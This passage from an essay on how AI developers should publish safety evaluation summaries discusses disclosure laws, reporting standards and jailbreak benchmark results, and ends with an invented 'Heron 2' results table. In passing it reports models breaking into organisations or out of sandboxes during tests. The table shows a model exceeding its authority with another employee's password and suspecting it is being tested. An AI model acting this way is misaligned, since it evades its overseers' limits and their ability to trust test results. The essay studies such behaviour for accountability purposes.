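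OpenAI's customers did not obviously leave. The Business Times published *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* (2026) in mid-August. Six weeks later, Axios reported a much higher figure in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources. The second figure is uncertain, and the two may not measure quite the same thing.

Customers may care about safety even though OpenAI's revenue grew. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra between the two reports, and demand for a much better model could easily have outweighed any sales lost because the incidents reduced trust. Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests, so customers who wanted to punish OpenAI could not switch to a rival with a clean record. Customers were reacting to news of a break-in as well as to any published evaluation.

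The pauses show that OpenAI changed its behaviour, but it had several reasons to, including the danger of a repeat. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of test results changing a decision, and those results were internal. If OpenAI had released the model, it would have had to put them in a system card, so the prospect of publication may have influenced the decision. OpenAI may equally have judged that business customers would notice the faults within days. Jin and Leslie could separate the effect of a hygiene card on revenue from other causes because inspectors visited thousands of restaurants at random times, but there are only a few leading AI developers, and they choose when to publish.

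### When the victims are not customers

The strongest objection to relying on reputation is that most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers. Diners avoid a dirty restaurant to protect themselves, but a company buying a coding assistant has little reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers, even if the summary is clear.

Suppose a developer could halve a one-in-1,000 annual chance of a disaster that would cost the world $10 trillion. That reduction is worth $5 billion a year. If customers would bear 1% of the harm and paid the full value of their protection, the developer would earn $50 million a year from them. If the disaster would also wipe out the developer, a company worth $1.25 trillion, halving the risk is worth another $625 million a year to its owners. Together, these rewards are less than 14% of the benefit. If investigators could trace such a disaster to the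 right developer only one time in ten, the share would fall to about 2%.

The figures are invented, but the gap doesn't depend much on them. It grows with the size of the disaster, because customers remain a small share of the victims and owners cannot lose more than the company is worth. Better summaries cannot close the gap because, in the reputation model, they raise β (how much readers trust a score), whereas the objection is about R (how much a better opinion is worth to the developer).

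Regulators can raise R, because they can act on behalf of everyone at risk. They can also set a minimum level of safety instead of relying on reputation. Los Angeles did both. The cards rewarded good hygiene, and the county closed any restaurant that scored below 60 twice in a row. In Tsoy's model, a minimum never lowers total investment in safety, although a very strict one could drive the developer out of the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which is optimistic for AI. A regulator would need detailed results to enforce a minimum, because it would learn from a developer's verdict only that the developer was satisfied.

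Insurers price harm to outsiders to the extent that courts would make the developer pay for it. If good evaluation results lower the insurer's estimate of the chance of a full payout on a $1 billion policy from 2% a year to 1%, the fair premium falls by $10 million a year, which the developer saves by being safer. But that policy would cover only a ten-thousandth of the $10 trillion disaster, so insurance works best for accidents that are serious but not catastrophic.

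Insurers can act on ratings that the public never sees. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them confidentially. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees describes how the institute announces the grades to the industry's chief executives when they are together. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the grades when it sets premiums. The companies have a strong reason to press one another on safety, because an accident at one plant could turn the public against them all. AI developers share some of that risk, but they compete far more directly than electricity companies do and may see a rival's disgrace as an opportunity.

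Employees may care about harm to strangers for its own sake, and replacing employees is expensive. If a poor safety record made 20 senior researchers leave, and each cost $10 million to replace, the developer would lose $200 million, four times what customers paid for safety in the example. Employees can also correct a misleading summary if they are free to speak. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues note that OpenAI's contracts once barred departing employees from criticising the company, and that it removed those clauses only after the news site Vox exposed them. But the people who worry most about safety may be the first to resign, and those who remain may put less pressure on managers.

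## What a public summary should contain and what may be withheld

Regulators, insurers and employees can pressure a developer on behalf of people who are not its customers, but only if they know what its tests found. The law already requires the largest developers to publish something about their tests, though a few sentences would often be enough to comply.

### The legal minimum

In the European Union, developers can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires them to write a full report on each model for the EU's AI Office. They must also publish a shorter version, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms from the most advanced models. The public version needs only "high-level descriptions" of the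 risk assessment results and the safeguards, and developers can remove anything that would weaken those safeguards or expose sensitive commercial information.

The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to a small number of providers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that signing is optional because a company can demonstrate compliance in other ways. The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission is due to start enforcing them a year later.

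California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish certain "summaries" when they release a new frontier model. These must cover the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for it allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

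New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's law closely, so public summaries under the two laws will probably be similar. Illinois SB 315 addresses audits, and their value to outsiders depends on how much of the findings outsiders can read.

A verdict for each hazard would probably satisfy both the European code and the Californian law. Such a verdict is the third of the six levels of detail, which range from silence to the underlying evidence. A developer could write that it had assessed whether its model could help with biological weapons, that it judged the risk low, and that one outside organisation had tested the model for a week. It would not have to give the number of runs, a margin of error, or results with and without safeguards. The system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI already give far more detail than this.

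These duties still have some value. In Dye's model, developers with poor results hide by passing as developers that never ran any assessments, which they cannot do if they must summarise the assessments they ran. California's rule on redactions also helps readers tell whether a redaction is justified or merely convenient for the developer, provided that developers write more than "for security reasons".

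### Standards for reporting a test

Researchers have proposed much fuller standards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out what a developer should report about benchmark tests of chemical and biological ability. They took advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Criteria | Examples of what a developer should report |
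|---|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | 3 | Which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | Number of questions, source of the answer key, agreement between graders |
| Drawing out the model's ability | 3 | Version tested, safeguards switched on, tools provided |
| Model performance | 3 | Average or best score, uncertainty, number of runs |
| Comparison | 5 | How human experts scored, or why nobody tested them |
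| Interpretation | 5 | What evidence would have changed the conclusion |

A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement, one point for meeting the fuller version, and nothing otherwise. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or similar measure, and the full point also requires the number of runs. Graders score each test separately, except on interpretation, where one account can cover all the tests. Some criteria are alternatives, so only 20 of the 28 apply to a multiple-choice test with a human comparison group. The other eight concern the grading of written answers and tests without human comparisons.

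STREAM's criteria on interpretation address Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic never explained what result would have put a model at CB-2. They require a developer to state what evidence would have changed its conclusion and whether it committed to that interpretation in advance. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with an invented developer that registers its rule before testing. Under that rule, a score below 60%, the average for science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert laboratory skills. A higher score would only mean that more tests were needed. Registering the rule in advance makes it harder for a developer to move the threshold after seeing the score.

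The same group of criteria covers facts that developers have little reason to volunteer. One is how long the safety team had to consider the results before release, since a team may miss problems in two days that it would find in two weeks. Another is whether people inside the company disagreed about the risk, and how managers resolved it if they did.

The STREAM score measures how fully a developer describes a test, not how good the test was. A developer that ran a poor test and described it fully would get a perfect score. It could earn the full point for advance registration by admitting that it had registered nothing. McCaslin and colleagues chose this deliberately, because outsiders can discount a weak test if they know how weak it was. A high STREAM score is therefore no evidence that a model is safe.

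They also consider a report insufficient for independent scrutiny unless it fully satisfies every applicable criterion. This standard would motivate few developers, so partial marks are worth publishing too. The first version leaves out human uplift trials and offers only preliminary advice on them. This is a serious gap because these trials can remain informative after models have saturated benchmarks.

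STREAM is for readers with time and expertise. In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) designed a one-page format after reviewing 68 papers on problems with evaluation reporting. The card lists the languages and input types the developer tested, then gives each result with its benchmark, metric and prompting style. It has separate fields for safety results and outside risk assessments. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to come with a procedure for challenging its claims, including a named team and a timetable for replies.

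Dhar and colleagues tried to fill in cards for three models, all now old, and the safety fields stayed almost empty. They found no safety results for a small Qwen3 model. OLMo 2's developers had published one safety score, 80.6, averaged over six datasets, so readers could not tell whether the model did badly on toxicity, bias or something else. Google's launch post for Gemini 2.0 Flash described a review by its Responsibility and Safety Committee but gave no concrete findings.

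Omissions are easier to notice on a standard card than in prose, because they leave an empty field. This helps when developers choose what to report. But the preliminary card has no fields for margins of error, the number of runs or the state of the safeguards, so it would not be enough for judging a dangerous ability.

In *Evaluation Cards*, a separate project with a similar name, Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026) built software that collects already public results from different sources, matches up the names of models and benchmarks, and flags missing information. By June it covered 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and almost 102,000 results. For 96.5% of combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the results lacked at least one setting that another team would need to repeat the test. The median benchmark had 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

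Among 180 model-benchmark pairs for which both a developer and an outsider had reported a result, the outsiders supplied 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the developers supplied none.

Part of the gap may come from how the software gathers information. If a developer published a setting in a PDF and nobody copied it into the software's records, the setting presumably counts as missing. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching description in the project's main source of benchmark documentation, so the median was almost certain to be low.

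The disagreements between testers are harder to attribute to how the data were collected. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result. In 94 of the 181 cases where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the project's 5% threshold. A published score therefore often depends on who ran the test and how.

### What developers can fairly withhold

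None of these standards requires developers to publish everything. The *Issue Brief* on biological tests from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, sorts information into three tiers, which reflect the preliminary thinking of its member companies. The public would get the research question, the general method, an example task, the models tested, the main findings and the limitations. Trusted networks of government agencies, researchers and other developers would also get detailed methods and full threat models, which describe who might misuse a model and how. Specific weaknesses, training data and private test sets would go only to those who need them to deal with the risk.

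A developer can reasonably withhold working jailbreaks, laboratory steps, the names of dangerous agents, and details of unrepaired flaws, because these would help attackers. The Forum would even withhold the name of a tested model if the results could significantly increase biological risk and the model was not yet public. A developer could share details of a flaw more widely after repairing it, or after a set time such as 12 months.

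Danger to the public rarely justifies withholding the success rate, the number of runs, the state of the safeguards or the identity of the testers. Readers who learn that a model gave usable help in 4% of attempts still do not know which attempts worked, so publishing the rate is far less dangerous than publishing the help itself.

Comparisons between models need more care because they can show an attacker which model to choose. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* with eight models that anyone can download. A developer cannot repair copies that people already have. The researchers also could not recall a result once it was public, so they judged each decision by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical harm.

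They publish an overall grade for each model and its "resilience gap", which is how much more often it gives unsafe replies under attack than when the same requests are made plainly. For each hazard, they publish only a result pooled across all eight models. They expect never to publish more detail than this on indiscriminate weapons, where the worst outcome would be catastrophic and the main thing attackers lack is specialised knowledge. They plan to publish results for each model on child sexual exploitation, because child-safety experts told them these would be valuable to organisations that respond to such abuse.

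Besides the danger, Maple and colleagues pooled results because the benchmark used only 24 basic requests per hazard and its automatic judge still made more errors than MLCommons had aimed for. If a model answered 3 of 24 plain requests unsafely, its rate would be 12.5%, but a 95% confidence interval would run from about 4% to 31%. They decided to wait until they could publish individual results with proper margins of error. This is a good reason to delay a comparison, but a developer could abuse it by running too few tests to conclude anything and then citing the uncertainty.

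Pooling also hides large differences between models. Across the eight models, unsafe replies rose from 11.1% of plain requests to 18.7% under attack, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The three smaller models had an average gap of about 21 points, which implies that the five larger ones averaged close to zero. With pooled results, as with METR's industry-wide assessments, a developer that improved would share the credit with its rivals.

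A public summary should include the results behind each model's gap between unsafe replies under attack and unsafe replies to plain requests, because the gap alone can have several explanations. Three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than to plain requests. They may be robust, or they may have failed to understand the disguised requests. They may also refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, even when the underlying request is harmless.

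Publishing a test's questions can spoil the test, because developers can then train on them. Maple and colleagues therefore withhold the specific attacks, the disguised prompts, the code and the automatic judge's internal settings, but publish the scoring rules and the judge's measured error rates. A developer with a private test can likewise withhold the questions and report how many there were, what form they took and how it marked the answers.

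The summary should also include one example, with dangerous details redacted, as both STREAM and the Forum recommend. STREAM adds that readers should know whether the example is typical, because an unusually easy or hard one would mislead them.

Keeping test questions private can make the published score more informative, because a rise in the score is less likely to come from training on the test. But outsiders cannot check questions they have never seen, so someone independent needs access to them. MLCommons reserves its full records for authorised auditors and researchers, and one of its member organisations has reviewed the attacks.

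Trade secrets cover how a developer built its model, including the training data, computing power and techniques behind its performance, but not how the finished model behaved in a safety test. The difficult cases concern elicitation, meaning the prompts, tools and extra training that testers use to draw out a model's full ability. Readers need to know about elicitation because a low score may only mean that the testers made little effort. But the techniques may be commercially valuable and could help someone misuse the model.

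The Forum would keep elicitation details within trusted networks, although it acknowledges that many experts wanted them to be public. It suggests that developers could at least publish the hours they spent on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues want a fuller account but let developers leave out sensitive parts without losing marks. To do so, developers must show those parts to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, which then vouches for them in the report.

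One of Anthropic's reasons for removing evidence from METR's November review of its research was the fear of spurring rivals to race. That fear can justify withholding the methods that made research faster, and perhaps the size of the gain from each, but it is a poor reason to withhold safety results. Reading that a model had broken out of its sandbox in 3% of runs would not help a rival build models faster. High capability scores might spur rivals on, but developers print those on their launch pages, and a company that advertises a score cannot reasonably claim it is too dangerous for a safety summary.

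When a public summary is too long, information should be moved to an appendix, never removed. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues interviewed evaluators, engineers and policy staff, and the policy staff said they had too little time to piece together technical details, so their software offers two views of the same record. For example, when nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model, readers see a plain-language explanation of the gap in the summary view and a list of the missing settings in the research view.

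How much a developer should publish may also depend on what it finds. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some experts want more openness when a developer claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. The details are then less likely to cause harm, and outsiders need them to check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, its developer may choose to publish little more than the overall risk level.

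That exception would now cover leading models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, and neither company would get credit for improving if it published only a risk level. A developer can avoid this by publishing how often its safeguards fail while keeping the details of the dangerous ability private.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) proposes rules for withholding information as part of a four-level "disclosure ladder" that weighs openness against dangerous information and commercial confidentiality. A researcher who withholds something should list what is missing, justify the decision, explain what reduces the resulting problems and how others can get access, and name a condition for reconsidering. Navaie wrote the ladder for research papers, but the rules would suit system cards just as well. So far, Navaie has shown only that graders can apply the wider scoring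 scheme fairly consistently to eight research papers.

It would be particularly useful for the summary to state what would lead the developer to reconsider withholding information. For example, if a developer promises to describe a flaw once the software's maker has repaired it, outsiders can check whether it does. Readers also need someone other than the developer to tell them whether the withheld text could change the conclusion. Such independent checks may be rare. In a pilot sample of ten alignment papers, Navaie found none that cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its central claim, though only one person coded the sample.

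### One model, summarised three ways

In this invented example, a developer releases a model called Heron 2 to replace Heron 1. The developer tests each model on four hazards and records how often it does something harmful.

The shortest summary is a verdict:

> Heron 2 is low risk. It is below our limits for all four hazards.

Heron 1 received the same verdict. A reader can conclude that the developer ran some tests and was satisfied with the results, but has no reason to think better or worse of it.

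The second summary is an average:

> Across four hazards, Heron 2's average rate of harmful results was 10.5%, down from 16.8% for Heron 1.

A reader would conclude from this that the new model is more than a third safer and would credit the developer for the work. The reader cannot tell which hazards the model improved on, whether the safeguards were on, or how much of the change was due to chance.

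The third summary is a one-page table. The developer ran each test on Heron 1 the same number of times, and figures in brackets are for that model.

| | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Fraud | Exceeding its authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful result | Usable help with a known agent | Break-in to a simulated company | Simulated victim sends money | Action outside the assigned task |
| Tests planned and run | 2 planned, 1 run; no time for a trial with novices | 1 planned, 1 run | 1 planned, 1 run | 1 planned, 1 run |
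| Version tested | Near-final | Released | Released | Snapshot from six weeks before release |
| Runs with safeguards, and again without | 400 | 200 | 500 | 50 |
| Harmful without safeguards | 61% (35%) | 70% (55%) | 66% (64%) | 22% (26%) |
| Harmful with safeguards | 4% (1%) | 14% (24%) | 18% (30%) | 6% (12%) |
| 95% interval, with safeguards | 2.5% to 6.4% | 9.9% to 19.5% | 14.9% to 21.6% | 2.1% to 16.2% |
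| Change since Heron 1, with safeguards | Up 3 points | Down 10 points | Down 12 points | Down 6 points |
| Worst case, with safeguards | Correct advice on one difficult step | Control of the whole network | Victim sends all savings | Use of another employee's password |
| Developer's limit, with safeguards | 5%; result is 1 point below | 30%; 16 points below | 40%; 22 points below | 20%; 14 points below |
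| Runs in which the model suspected a test | 2% (2%) | 5% (4%) | 3% (3%) | 40% (16%) |
| Tester and access | Outside laboratory; five days, could not read the model's reasoning | Developer; full access | Developer; full access | Outside evaluator; two weeks, could read the model's reasoning |
| Redactions | Agent and prompts; a government institute read them and says the conclusion stands | Two unrepaired software flaws; no effect on the rate | None | Design of the monitoring system; the evaluator says readers cannot fully check the rate without it |

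A reader of the table can conclude that Heron 2 is worse than Heron 1 on biological weapons, probably the most serious of the four hazards, because it gave usable help four times as often with its safeguards on. The developer's verdict is accurate, because 4% is below the 5% limit. But the interval extends to 6.4%, so the true rate may be over the limit, and the developer skipped the trial that might have helped to determine whether it is.

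The results without safeguards help explain the decline. Usable help rose from 35% for Heron 1 to 61% for Heron 2, so the model itself became more capable. Heron 1's safeguards let through about one harmful answer in 35, while Heron 2's let through about one in 15. If Heron 2's safeguards had worked as well as Heron 1's, its rate with safeguards would have been 1.7%. The developer has therefore failed to keep its safeguards in line with the model's ability.

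The developer deserves credit for its progress on cyberattacks. Although the model became better at breaking in, the success rate of attacks with the safeguards on fell from 24% to 14%. The safeguards now stop four in five of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, up from just over half. A cautious reader might still want an outsider to repeat the test, because the developer ran it alone.

The last column gives little reason for praise or blame. The rate halved because the model overstepped in three of 50 runs instead of six, which could easily be chance. Heron 2 also suspected a test far more often than Heron 1, and the developer had six more weeks to change it before release.

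Three improvements outweighed one serious decline in the average. If a reader gives biological weapons ten times the weight of each of the other hazards, the average rises from 5.8% to 6.0%, and the improvement disappears.

The version people read also affects the developer's incentive to improve Heron 3. If they see only the verdict, the developer gains nothing by repairing Heron 3's biological safeguards. If they see the average, reducing harmful biological answers from 4% to 1% improves it by the same amount as reducing fraud from 18% to 15%. If they see the table, the developer knows that officials and reporters can and will check whether the biological result has improved since last time.

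Almost everything in the table would fit the Forum's public tier. It contains no prompts, no laboratory steps and no flaw that an attacker could use. Experts would need a fuller report behind it, with an example question, the grading method and a human comparison, to satisfy STREAM. People who read only one line need a verdict, and the developer could write a much better one from the same results:

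> The model poses a low risk for cyberattacks and fraud. Protection against biological misuse has weakened, and harmful answers may exceed our 5% limit. We tested too little to know whether the model stays within its authority more reliably than before.
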